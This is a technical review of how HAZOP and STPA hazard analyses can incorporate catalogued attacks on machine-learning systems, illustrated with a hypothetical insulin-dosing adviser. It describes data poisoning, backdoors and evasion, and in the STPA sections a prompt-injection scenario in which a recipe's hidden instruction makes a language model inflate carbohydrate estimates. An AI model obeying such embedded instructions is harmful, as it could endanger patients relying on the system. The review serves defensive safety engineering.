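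| Incapable | New | Part of the data can't be labelled |

This definition restricts "perturbed" to attacks, although in ordinary English the word would also cover random noise. A team that applies the word to the training data gets the deviation "perturbed dataset", which Qi and colleagues record as an attack, with data poisoning as the threat. The deviation "attacked" appears in three rows.

| Node | Deviation | Threat | Cause | Safeguard |
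|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | The input data is contaminated | Detection based on where the data came from |
| Model deployment | Attacked | Robustness attacks | Someone inserts a calculated disturbance into the input | Defensive distillation |
| Model deployment | Attacked | Backdoor | Someone inserts a disturbance into the input | Methods that explain how the model treated the input |

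The catalogues use the term "evasion" for "robustness attacks". Only three of the 27 rows in the published tables, which Qi and colleagues mark as partial, include an attack.

### What "attacked" adds

A team can write the first of these rows only if it already knows about poisoning. Like "poisoned", "attacked" gives a cause without specifying what is wrong with the data, and "the input data is contaminated" doesn't specify it either. The derivation procedure in the previous section keeps the deviation and moves the attack to the "causes" column, whereas HILLS does nearly the reverse.

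The node is more helpful than the guideword here. A HAZOP of the vehicle in operation has no obvious place for data poisoning, which happens before launch. Once "data collection" is a node, the team can identify poisoning using the guideword "as well as", just as it could for the insulin adviser's user records. The lifecycle level of HILLS may therefore be more useful than its new guidewords, although Qi and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

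Guidewords for attacks may also lead analysts to consider attacks only in the rows that use those words. Qi and colleagues warn that outsiders could interfere with the vehicle's data transmission. Yet the causes they list for that node are missing sensor data, corrupted sensor data, a hardware breakdown, and conflicting or late information, and they attribute none of these to an attacker. Their safeguard against corrupted data is a more reliable camera, which wouldn't stop someone from altering the images after they leave the camera.

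A more specific fault is that the backdoor row covers only the disturbed input, which triggers a backdoor the attacker must have planted earlier. Elsewhere, Qi and colleagues do mention that attackers may modify the dataset, the training or the model's structure, but a team that relied on the row alone would watch the camera images and leave the training data unguarded.

The safeguards also need checking. The row lists defensive distillation, which trains a network to be less sensitive to small changes in its input, but includes no evidence that it works against an attacker who expects it. A team that borrowed the row would have to find out whether researchers had already broken the defence. In the text, Qi and colleagues also cite a backdoor detector for tree ensembles, a different kind of model from the neural network in their vehicle.

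Model inversion doesn't appear in the published tables, and the five new guidewords would be unlikely to lead a team to it, because they all describe something wrong with data or settings and model inversion requires no such fault. This gap may matter little for a vehicle looking for a dock, but it would matter much more if engineers reused the guidewords for the insulin adviser.

Qi and colleagues connect the levels by matching guidewords. "No action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level share the word "no", so the team should ask whether the two are causally related. But Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guidewords is "a quite subjective activity". Two experts may use different words for the same cause, in which case the match fails. Matching also doesn't help with attacks, because "attacked" appears only at the lifecycle level. The analyst has to work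 out unaided how poisoned data could lead to an erratic trajectory. The paper also sketches a Bayesian network, a diagram that would link threats, causes and safeguards by probability. The network's numbers are only illustrative, and Qi and colleagues describe its practical use as an open challenge.

The case study had no comparison group. Nobody analysed the same vehicle with standard guidewords, so it is impossible to say whether an ordinary team would have missed poisoning or backdoors. Qi and colleagues take a team of experts for granted and don't describe one at work. Researchers who put "perturbed by external attackers" on a list of guidewords obviously know about such attacks already. HILLS shows that a HAZOP worksheet can hold known attacks, but not that its guidewords lead people to attacks they hadn't thought of. (Some of the same researchers later developed a layered version of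 STPA, called DeepSTPA.)

### Attacks as causes: the TIGARS golf cart

The TIGARS vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land. It combined YOLO with a stereo camera and lidar, which measures distance by laser, to decide when to accelerate and brake (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*).

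The security work drew on PAS 11281, a 2018 code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. Adelard, a London safety consultancy that took part in TIGARS, developed the code. PAS 11281 warns that security concerns can change where a system's boundaries lie, which other systems affect its safety, who has a stake in it, and whether the designers' safety assumptions still hold.

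Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, describe a "security-informed" HAZOP that they had already used on industrial systems. It adds security guidewords and includes security experts on the team with the safety engineers, so that both groups can judge how likely an attacker is to exploit a weakness and how well a safeguard would work. For the golf cart, however, they used only standard guidewords for data flows and data values, and added malicious acts to the possible causes. They don't list who attended that session.

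They assumed a capable attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. They focused on three interfaces involving machine learning components, such as object detection. The row they published concerns the camera.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guideword | Data flow: no action |
| Deviation | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure; someone tampers with the lens |
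| Hazard | The cart makes unnecessary safety stops |
| Existing safeguards | Cross-check with lidar; checks before each test |
| Recommendations | Add a check that the camera feed is working; add a check of image quality |

The matching rows in HILLS, for the flow from the camera to the object detector, list lost sensor data as the only cause. The TIGARS row lists both an attack and a hardware fault without using a special guideword, and the image quality check it recommends could help with both. Bloomfield and colleagues considered accidents and attacks in a single analysis, while Frempong-Kore and colleagues used two passes.

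Unnecessary stops are a hazard because the cart might stop in the middle of a junction. In separate laboratory tests, a single brake signal prevented the cart from accelerating again until it had stopped completely, and the cart sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance. The project proposed that the cart should respond only to several brake signals in a row. That would filter out a momentary misreading, but an attacker who can cause one false detection may well be able to cause several.

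The main finding about the machine learning interfaces was that attackers who can modify these components' inputs or outputs are a credible threat. Participants in the session also suggested extra alarms and monitoring. These conclusions are sensible but hardly specific to machine learning. Bloomfield and colleagues note that false data sent to the cart's conventional speed planner could make it hit an obstacle that the lidar had already detected. Similarly, a covered lens would defeat any system that depends on a camera.

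The session probably found so little specific to machine learning for two reasons. First, it examined interfaces in the working cart, so a poisoned training set could appear only as a possible cause of wrong outputs. The project did list training data and open-source machine learning software among the supply-chain issues to consider. Second, the session was step 4 of a seven-step risk assessment, and TIGARS applied only that step to the cart. Analysts develop specific attack scenarios in step 5 and rank them in step 6 by their consequences and the skill they require. Step 5 looks like a natural place to consult a catalogue of attacks.

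Bloomfield and colleagues recommend doing a security-informed hazard analysis during development, then reviewing it periodically once the vehicle is in use and whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears. A new release of ATLAS could be such information. They expect companies to find PAS 11281 challenging and would accept a partial version for an immature project. They also call for more training, because many of the decisions depend on expert judgement.

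### Starting from how perception fails

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, derive guidewords without considering attackers. They ask how cameras and the networks that process their images can misrepresent the road to a vehicle. The decision-making software has no other information about the road to check against, so even a correct decision rule can lead to a collision.

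They went through the eleven standard guidewords and asked what each could mean for such a picture. Most have a counterpart in real malfunctions.

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system misses something relevant | It overlooks pedestrians partly hidden by trees or by another person |
| More | It reports more things than are relevant | An aircraft taxiing aid marks joins in the concrete as painted lines |
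| As well as | It reports something that isn't there | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Other than | It puts something in the wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Late | It identifies something too late for safety | An Uber test car identifies Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before hitting her |
| Intermittent | It detects something in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class | The same car reclassifies Herzberg repeatedly before the impact |

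They dropped "before" and "after" because the content of the picture matters, not the order in which the system filled it in. They kept "reverse" for a change of sign, such as when the system reports that a pedestrian walking towards the car is walking away. They concede that "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of" overlap, and that experience might reduce them to false positives and false negatives.

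They added only one guideword, "intermittent". It is logically a special case of "no", but they wanted a separate word so that people would consider it. The Uber case suggests why. The software discarded the record of Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her, so it could not properly predict her path across the road. A team that asked only whether the car had detected her might have missed that fault.

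For lane position, lane curvature and the distance to the vehicle ahead, the causes in their worksheets include a faulty sensor, misinterpreted data, values out of range and poor conditions, none of which is an attack. The deviations would easily cover attacks, though. Hiding a person from the detector produces "no", and altering a road sign so that the network misreads it produces "other than". "Intermittent" also describes how the system behaves and can have an accidental cause, so it meets the conditions that "attacked" doesn't.

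Molloy and McDermid consider the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway. They reply that such malfunctions have occurred in vehicles already on the road. This shows that designers miss such problems, but not that they would have found them by using the guidewords. Molloy and McDermid chose the words partly to fit known malfunctions, so the same malfunctions can't be used to test them. They were starting to try the method on a small delivery robot in a university building.

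### Language models

Deviations are harder to define for a language model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that the idea of a deviation works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow. A general-purpose model may do almost anything its users ask, so its design intent is much vaguer. McDermid and colleagues consider what would happen if engineers adapted such a model to a particular job, such as planning voyages for autonomous ships.

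McDermid and colleagues suggest two ways to extend HAZOP to these cases. One starts with general ways for AI to go wrong, such as a difference between a model's training data and the conditions it meets in use, and asks what each would mean in the application. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, the team might ask whether the road signs differ. The other takes "deviation classes" from what red teams and other testers have already found. Of these proposals, this comes closest to using attack results in a HAZOP of a language model, but McDermid and colleagues call the extension a research issue and give no guideword list or worked example. They also doubt that everything would fit, and treat the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as a "particular risk" with effects too broad for one deviation. They compare it to an aircraft engine that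 bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together.

A short search in December 2026 found no published HAZOP of a language model system, and none that covers prompt injection, though one may exist. Several works come close. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among risk-management strategies for systems built on language models. Menon and Rainer (2025) adapt HAZOP to ethical hazards of systems that include AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool that runs on a language model. One of the hazards is a tampered system description that steers the analysis, which is close to indirect prompt injection. Other studies use a language model to carry out the HAZOP. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the resulting scenarios were semantically valid. Fulford,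 Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tested the approach on a portable system for producing drinking water.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose going through HAZOP guidewords to test whether a decision-maker understands the planned deployment of an AI coding agent. They haven't yet tried the test on anyone. A HAZOP team may find more use in their advice that AI developers describe each model's failure modes and the ways to attack it, so that customers don't have to work these out for themselves. The company behind the insulin adviser could then start from the known weaknesses of the language model it had bought, instead of a general catalogue of attacks.

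The insulin adviser can illustrate how the published approaches might handle prompt injection, although nobody has tried them on such a system. With HILLS, the team would apply "perturbed" to the meal note and record prompt injection as the threat, provided that somebody already knew about it. With the TIGARS approach, the team would apply "more" to the carbohydrate estimate and then look for causes. The language model might have counted pasta that the patient skipped, or a pasted recipe might contain a hidden instruction, but someone would have to know that hidden instructions are possible. A team that followed Molloy and McDermid would start with faults seen in use. It might notice that the same note produces different estimates on different days, label this "intermittent", and never think about attackers. A catalogue could supply the missing knowledge in each case, and a team using the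 TIGARS worksheet could record it in the existing "causes" column.

| Approach | Where attack knowledge enters | Who supplies it | What the work showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILLS, by Qi and colleagues | The guideword "perturbed" and the deviation "attacked" | The researchers who wrote the guidewords | A worksheet can hold known attacks; there was no comparison with standard HAZOP |
| TIGARS, by Bloomfield and colleagues | The "causes" column | The team; the general method calls for security experts | Standard guidewords led to rows with both accidental and malicious causes on one research vehicle; there was no comparison |
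| Perception guidewords, by Molloy and McDermid | Nowhere | Nobody | Known malfunctions fit the guidewords; the worked examples do not test whether the words find new ones |
| Deviation classes, by McDermid and colleagues | The deviations themselves | Red teams and other testers of the model | Nothing yet; it is a proposal |

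## Where do catalogue entries fit in an STPA analysis?

A HAZOP team can put an attack in the guideword or in the "causes" column. STPA offers less choice because its first three steps cover what must not happen, and analysts consider how it could happen only in the fourth, where they write loss scenarios. An entry such as "Poison Training Data" describes a way of making something happen, so it normally belongs in that fourth step.

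The rules for writing unsafe control actions also keep attacks out of the third step. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) requires each unsafe control action to include a context, which is the true state of affairs that makes the action unsafe. The controller's beliefs, and the reasons for them, belong in the next step. "The dose model recommends insulin when glucose is already low" is a proper unsafe control action for the insulin adviser. "The dose model recommends insulin when someone has falsified the readings" isn't, because insulin is dangerous at a low glucose level whether or not anyone has falsified the readings.

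Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". They make no such claim for causes, and several of their lists of causes end with "other problems", so analysts who add attacks in the fourth step are extending lists that were already open-ended.

An entry can still affect the earlier steps. Each unsafe control action must lead to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss. If an analyst finds an important unsafe control action that matches no hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise revising the hazards. Similarly, a catalogue entry that fits nowhere on the control structure may mean the analyst has left out a loss, a source of data or a whole control loop.

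### How analysts build a loss scenario

In the *STPA Handbook*, the analyst works backwards from an unsafe control action to its possible causes. The controller may have failed physically, its control algorithm (the rule by which it chooses actions) may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. If the process model is wrong, the analyst looks at the feedback behind it. The feedback may have been false, late or missing, the controller may have misread it, or the designers may never have provided any.

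One of the Handbook's examples is an aircraft whose automatic brakes don't engage after landing. The brake controller treats the aircraft as still in the air because it has received no touchdown signal. Leveson and Thomas mark this version as unfinished because it doesn't explain the missing signal. The finished version gives several explanations, including a failed sensor, a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal, and a wet runway on which the wheels slide instead of turning.

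To cover security, the analyst asks one more question about each part of the loop. For feedback and control actions, the analyst asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or gain access to the information, and for the control algorithm, whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw. In the braking example, an adversary could spoof a low wheel speed or cut the power to the sensors.

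These questions would easily lead an analyst to consider falsified glucose readings. They would lead less easily to fake patients in the training data, and an analyst might not think of a recipe that contains instructions for a language model. (The list includes "inject", but there it means inserting false information into a channel.) A catalogue of attacks on machine learning can make the general question more specific.

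Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that "the scenario process feels ad-hoc" and proposes a stricter procedure for this fourth step, with four classes of scenario. In class 1, the feedback correctly shows the context, but the controller gives the unsafe control action anyway. In class 2, the feedback is unsafe. The other two classes cover the path from the controller to the process, and the process itself. Thomas reports that the procedure made analyses more rigorous and repeatable in real-world tests and often caught previously unknown flaws, although its extra rules take longer to teach.

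In this procedure, analysts write broad scenarios and look for broad solutions before they look for detailed causes. They would use catalogue entries to find the detailed causes. Thomas says the quick way to find these causes is to ask subject-matter experts why the controller would make such a decision, which took under 15 minutes on one real project. If none of the experts knows about attacks on machine learning, a catalogue could partly make up for the missing knowledge.

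### Prompts and checklists

An analyst can turn an entry into a question or attach it to a part of the loop as a possible causal factor. The table shows both uses for the insulin adviser. The second and third columns work as a checklist, and the last column contains prompts.

| Part of the control structure | Accidental causal factor | Catalogue entry | The entry as a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose readings | The app repeats an old reading | Evasion | How could someone alter the readings by amounts that everyone would accept? |
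| Dose model | The training data contains few low readings | Poisoning | Who could add histories to the training data, and would the accuracy tests reveal it? |
| Meal note | The patient forgets to mention a snack | Prompt injection | Whose text reaches the language model, and what could it make the model report? |
| Recommended dose | The app sends it to the wrong account | Model inversion | What could an outsider learn from thousands of recommendations? |

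The checklist is quicker to use, but it encourages analysts to list individual causal factors instead of writing scenarios. Leveson and Thomas call this the most common mistake at this step. An analyst who writes only "sensor failure" and "loss of power" can easily overlook how several factors interact. In their view, listing factors this way turns STPA into failure modes and effects analysis, an older method that considers the failure of one component at a time.

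The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why interactions between components matter. In Thomas's account, the spacecraft unfolded its legs as planned during the descent, which caused vibration within the design limits. Sensors in the feet sent a brief signal, as specified. The computer treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, also as specified, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h. A list of component failures would not have included this accident, because every component met its specification.

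Someone can use a list of attacks just as badly, by ticking "poisoning" beside the dose model and moving on.

According to Shigeru Kanemoto, who led a Japanese committee on STPA, the method replaced the term "hazard causal factors" with "loss scenarios" because the older term led people to treat causes as a checklist. His account is in *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由*, an October 2025 article from JASA, a Japanese trade association for embedded systems. Leveson's 2011 textbook had a control-loop diagram labelled with causal factors, and the committee called these labels "guidewords". As Kanemoto remembers it, Leveson said in a 2015 discussion in Japan that "hazard causal factors" had been the wrong term for this reason. The committee then renamed its guidewords "hint words". This is one person's memory of a conversation ten years earlier, but it agrees with the warning in the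 Handbook.

### Four attacks on the control loop

Evasion acts on feedback. The attacker alters the glucose readings between the sensor and the dose model, so the analyst places the attack on that arrow of the diagram. But the size of the alteration matters. Suppose the patient's glucose is 3.4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), below the 3.9 threshold for low glucose. If the attacker changes the reading to 9, a nurse would also be misled, and a check for sudden jumps might catch the change.

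A subtler attacker could keep every change within the sensor's normal error. A nurse would still interpret the readings correctly, and only the dose model would err. The large change belongs to Thomas's class 2 because the feedback is false. The small changes are closer to class 1 because the feedback is roughly right but the model responds to it wrongly. An analyst who asks only whether someone could falsify the readings may dismiss a change of 0.2 mmol/L as harmless. The evasion entry helps here because it describes how changes that look normal can still produce a wrong output.

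Poisoning acts on the controller's learned model. In a conventional controller, engineers can separate the control algorithm, which chooses actions, from the process model, which represents the process being controlled. The dose model may have learned both from the same data, so false histories in that data can distort both.

However, the attacker's false histories enter the monthly retraining loop, not the dosing loop that runs while the patient uses the product. Poisoning is therefore false feedback in the retraining loop, and it becomes a flawed control algorithm in the dosing loop. An analyst who drew only the dosing loop could write "the dose model is flawed" but couldn't use the diagram to find out why.

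Prompt injection lets commands arrive through a data channel. The Handbook includes unsafe instructions from another controller among its causes, but it expects the analyst to have found them in the third step, when examining that controller. If a patient pastes a recipe into a meal note, the recipe's author can give the language model instructions. The author isn't on the diagram, so the analyst won't have examined what instructions they might give.

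*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues against security specialists' frequent comparison of the two attacks. The NCSC published it in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the input as an instruction. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

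Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or mark which text is data, but David C expects such measures only to reduce the risk. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. He recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice.

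An STPA analyst who accepts this argument can't close a scenario by listing "the language model ignores instructions in meal notes" as a safeguard. The analyst would be safer assuming that an attacker can choose the language model's output, then working out what follows. In the insulin adviser, that output is only a carbohydrate estimate, so the analyst would next examine what the dose model does with an absurd estimate. If the company later allowed the language model to change the patient's dose settings, the same recipe could trigger a control action directly, and the analyst would have to redraw the control structure.

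The diagram may also need separate arrows for inputs with different levels of authority. Damianakis and Psounis summarise how language model companies rank the authority of inputs. A user's own message has medium authority, while text quoted inside it has none. The insulin adviser puts both into one text field, and a single arrow labelled "meal note" doesn't distinguish them. With one arrow for the patient's own words and another for pasted text, the analyst can see that a stranger may have written part of the input.

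The analysis of the insulin adviser lists disclosure of health data as a loss in step one, so model inversion can explain how putting a leaky dose model into service leads to that loss. If injury were the only listed loss, the analyst would have no reason to write a scenario about model inversion, because it doesn't lead to an unsafe dose. The Handbook's security question mentions disclosure to an adversary, but every scenario still has to end in a listed loss.

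### Four routes to the same unsafe control action

The following four scenarios could lead to the unsafe control action "the dose model recommends insulin when glucose is already low". In each, the patient's true glucose level is 3.4 mmol/L. The first two come from the control loop alone, and catalogue entries prompted the other two.

**A stale reading.** The patient cycles home with the phone in a bag, and the phone loses contact with the sensor. The app passes the last reading, 7.0, to the dose model again without marking it as 25 minutes old. Meanwhile, the patient's glucose falls to 3.4. When the patient enters a meal, the dose model recommends a full dose. An analyst can reach this scenario by asking what happens when feedback doesn't arrive in time.

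The dose model handles low readings after exercise badly and recommends insulin. The patient has confirmed hundreds of sensible recommendations and confirms this one out of habit, without looking. The pump delivers the insulin, and the patient recovers by eating sweets that never appear in a meal note. The record shows a low reading, a confirmed dose and no lasting harm. The retraining team treats confirmations as a sign that recommendations were right, so the next dose model has the same fault. The analyst finds this scenario by examining the patient as a controller and then following the patient's records into the retraining loop.

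**Prompt injection.** The patient feels shaky, drinks a small smoothie to raise their glucose, and pastes the recipe into the meal note. The recipe contains a hidden instruction to report ten times the actual carbohydrate, so the language model reports 200 grams instead of 20. The dose model receives the correct low glucose reading, but meals that large almost always needed insulin in its training data, so it recommends a dose while the patient is trying to recover from low glucose.

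In a poisoning attack, someone registers several hundred fake users and uploads histories in which people with low glucose take insulin and come to no harm. The company trains its next dose model on data that includes these histories. Its accuracy tests measure the average error over all readings, and few readings are low, so the average barely changes. The dose model then receives a correct reading of 3.4 and recommends insulin.

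In both the habit scenario and the poisoning scenario, misleading histories enter the training data. The habit scenario alone could lead a team that had never heard of poisoning to test each new dose model separately on low readings. That test would also catch this poisoning attack, though not necessarily a backdoor.

Now suppose the designers add a fixed rule to the app, written in ordinary code, that blocks any dose when the latest reading is below 3.9.

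| Scenario | What prompted it | Latest reading the app has | Does the fixed rule block the dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale reading | The loop | 7.0 | No |
| Confirmation by habit | The loop | 3.4 | Yes |
| Prompt injection | A catalogue entry | 3.4 | Yes |
| Poisoning | A catalogue entry | 3.4 | Yes |

The rule blocks both attacks, and the designers can write it without knowing about either. The stale reading gets past it, so they might add a second rule that blocks doses when the latest reading is more than ten minutes old. An attacker who sent old readings with new timestamps would get past both rules. To stop this, the sensor would have to sign its readings so that the app could detect forgeries, and the designers are unlikely to pay for signing unless someone has considered an attacker.

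### Losses first or threats first?

The fixed rule is a small example of what Young and Leveson had in mind when they developed STPA-Sec. They object to security analyses that begin by listing possible attackers and then add a defence against each. They argue that there are too many threats for this, and that an analyst who prepares for the wrong ones will protect the wrong things. Defences against skilled attackers also don't necessarily stop unskilled ones, because a simple mistake in the requirements may let anyone in.

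A list of unacceptable losses is much shorter than a list of threats. Young and Leveson also expect the threats to a system to far outnumber its weaknesses, so that controlling one weakness can block several threats, including some that nobody has identified. Designers can change their own system but have little influence over attackers.

Their example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran. As they describe it, the controller's estimate of the centrifuges' speed was too low, and it commanded them to spin faster when they were already at their maximum. A broken sensor could have caused the same error. An engineer who had asked what would happen if the speed feedback was wrong could have protected the centrifuges without knowing that anyone planned to attack them.

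Leaving threats to the last step has its own weakness, though, because analysts may be unable to write scenarios about attacks they have never heard of. Pereira, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *A STAMP-based ontology approach to support safety and security analyses*, report from experience that the guidewords of STPA-Sec weren't enough for systems engineers, who also needed information about how attacks work.

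Pereira and colleagues therefore built a store of knowledge from earlier analyses, with a tool that suggests causal factors, attacks and countermeasures. In a preliminary evaluation on an aviation case, engineers found more security scenarios with the tool than with STPA-Sec alone. Engineers who used only STPA-Sec also left some hazardous control actions unaddressed. This supports giving analysts a list of attacks, though the case came from aviation and the additional scenarios may not have been important.

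Others have tried to fill the same gap. De Souza, César and colleagues (2020), in *Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios*, note that STPA uses no threat models at this step, and add Microsoft's list of six threats. Hirata worked on both this study and the previous one, so they are not fully independent. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2021) bases the control structure on data flows. A reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History* for that paper notes that it also introduces new guidewords for finding causes in the fourth step.

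None of this contradicts Young and Leveson, whose argument is about the order of the analysis. Pereira and colleagues are concerned with what analysts need to know when they reach the last step. A team can start from losses, find its unsafe control actions without a list, and then consult a catalogue.

### STPA for machine learning without attack lists

Most analysts who have applied STPA to machine learning systems have not considered attackers. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 such analyses, selected from 144 papers found in a search. Its summary table lists security as a concern in five of the 31 and privacy in two.

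The survey identified two gaps. First, only two of the 31 studies modelled development as well as operation, although the cause of a failure may lie in the training data, the training process or the design of the model. Both were among the five studies that considered security. Second, every study treated a machine learning model as a single component. The first gap matters more for catalogue entries, because poisoning has to be placed somewhere in the analysis, as it did in HILLS.

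Qi and colleagues' DeepSTPA adds control loops for the stages of a model's life (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment) and for the layers inside the model. It treats developers as controllers and their design decisions as control actions. It also divides "provides an unsafe control action" into subtypes, using four words from HILLS: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed".

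DeepSTPA's worked example is an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error, guided by a reward function that scores its actions. In one unsafe control action, a developer writes an incomplete reward function, for example by leaving out a secondary goal. In another, a developer chooses the wrong hyperparameters. Inside the model, a layer may extract too little information from its input. None of the five numbered examples uses "perturbed", and the causes they list are faults of design or training. DeepSTPA therefore has places to list attacks but does not list any.

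Some of the examples also do not keep the steps of STPA separate. A layer that extracts too little information is a cause of a bad braking decision, so under the Handbook's rules it would be a causal factor, not an unsafe control action.

Qi and colleagues rate ordinary STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively", though DeepSTPA takes more time and effort. They assigned these ratings themselves and give no hazard counts, and their baseline is someone else's earlier analysis of a simple braking system. They acknowledge that the result is unsurprising, because more control loops give an analyst more unsafe control actions to find. They also say, correctly, that the original STPA can't find errors in development unless someone models development. But standard STPA can model development without an extension, as it does with the insulin adviser's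 retraining team.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) stay closer to the original method. They applied the Handbook's steps to three AI systems and used that experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Its prompts for loss scenarios don't include attacks. The analyst checks the control structure for poor decision-making, wrong process models and inadequate feedback, and can usually expect to find two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action.

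PHASE adds one type of scenario for AI, in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system does faster than its safeguards can keep up. For the insulin adviser, this would lead a team to ask what each monthly retraining had changed, and they could discover the effects of poisoning even if they didn't know the term.

One of the three systems closely resembles the insulin adviser. Researchers in Canada were developing an algorithm to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas, which delivers them without needing the patient's approval. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios for the device in operation. The scenarios include a badly designed reward function, a faulty glucose monitor, a damaged pump, and a monitor that takes readings more or less often than expected.

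None of the seven scenarios involves an attacker, although an attacker could imitate some of these faults, for example by falsifying the readings. This shows that prompts based only on the control loop can lead people to the right part of the system while they think only of accidents there. It isn't evidence that STPA fails to find attacks, because the analysts were doing a safety analysis of a research project and had no reason to ask STPA-Sec's extra question.

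The choice of losses had a similar effect. In the insulin case, the losses were injury or death, quality of life, efficiency and money. For an algorithm that warns doctors of infection in premature babies, the losses also included patient privacy. One resulting hazard was that nobody adequately evaluates the model and its output for privacy. Model inversion would fit under that hazard, but it would fit nowhere in the insulin case, even though the insulin algorithm depends on readings from patients' bodies. Rismani and colleagues argue that when analysts write down their losses first, other people can see what is missing and object. A reviewer who had read the catalogue entry for model inversion would have had good reason to object that the insulin list left out privacy.

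## What happens when software turns catalogue entries into scenarios?

Matching a list of attacks against every part of a system is repetitive work, and several research groups have tried using language models to do it. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first tool to automate part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning.

Their motivating example closely resembles the insulin adviser. The company that trains the model often makes neither the glucose meter nor the phone, and the patient may put the parts together at home. At the design stage, the company can't easily tell which security flaws the finished system will have.

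### From a device's documents to a scenario

The analyst supplies the control structure and a description of the device, and a separate program, MedAIScout, identifies the device's machine learning technique and a known attack on it. SAMD then works in three stages, none of which identifies losses or unsafe control actions.

1. It searches the device's documents for technologies such as communication protocols, operating systems and software libraries, and discards any term that doesn't appear there word for word.
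2. For each technology, it retrieves the ten most recent records from CVE, a public database of known flaws in particular products. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, then answers yes or no to whether an attacker could use the flaw to feed false data to the device's model.
3. For each flaw that passes, GPT-4o writes a scenario that combines the flaw with the known attack on the model. A fixed template divides it into reconnaissance, gaining access, privilege escalation, attack execution and impact.

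The tool therefore uses two kinds of list. A CVE record shows how an attacker could get into the system, and an entry for an attack on the model, such as evasion, suggests what the attacker could do to the data once inside. ATLAS mostly lists attacks on models.

Unlike an STPA analyst, SAMD starts with a flaw and works forward to the patient, which is close to the order Young and Leveson objected to. As a result, no stage checks whether every unsafe control action has a scenario.

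### What the evaluation measured

Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five medical devices cleared by the FDA, the US regulator. One, d-Nav, recommends insulin doses. The others measure bone density from CT scans, detect diabetic eye disease, grade embryos for fertility treatment, and measure pulse and breathing from video.

SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the devices' public documents. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57 as usable for injecting false data. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 36, a precision (the share of selected items that were relevant) of 63.2%. Fourteen of the 36 had no patch yet, which would be useful for a manufacturer to know regardless of its view of the scenarios.

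In a check for misses, none of 22 vulnerabilities sampled at random from the 108 that SAMD had rejected was relevant. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a sample of 22 would have missed all of them about one time in eighteen. The check also covered only records that SAMD had already retrieved, so it couldn't reveal a serious flaw that was eleventh in order of date. Nor could it reveal flaws in technologies that the devices' public documents don't mention, such as the firmware, which wasn't described for any of the five devices.

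Hallajiyan and colleagues generated one scenario for each of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities and report an average accuracy of 95.3% for these scenarios. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

| Device | Scenarios | Reported accuracy | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav (insulin) | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| ABMD (bone density) | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| IDx-DR (eye disease) | 17 | 76.5% | 13 |
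| KIDScore D3 (embryos) | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Oxehealth (pulse and breathing) | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Total | 36 | | 32 |

The reported figure is the average of the five percentages, (100 + 100 + 76.5 + 100 + 100) ÷ 5 = 95.3%. This gives the single embryo scenario as much weight as all 17 eye disease scenarios combined. Weighting every scenario equally gives (4 + 6 + 13 + 1 + 8) ÷ 36, or 89%.

Even the 89% figure depends on a person first removing the 21 vulnerabilities that SAMD selected wrongly. Otherwise, the tool would have written 57 scenarios. If all 21 extra ones were wrong, 32 (56%) would be correct.

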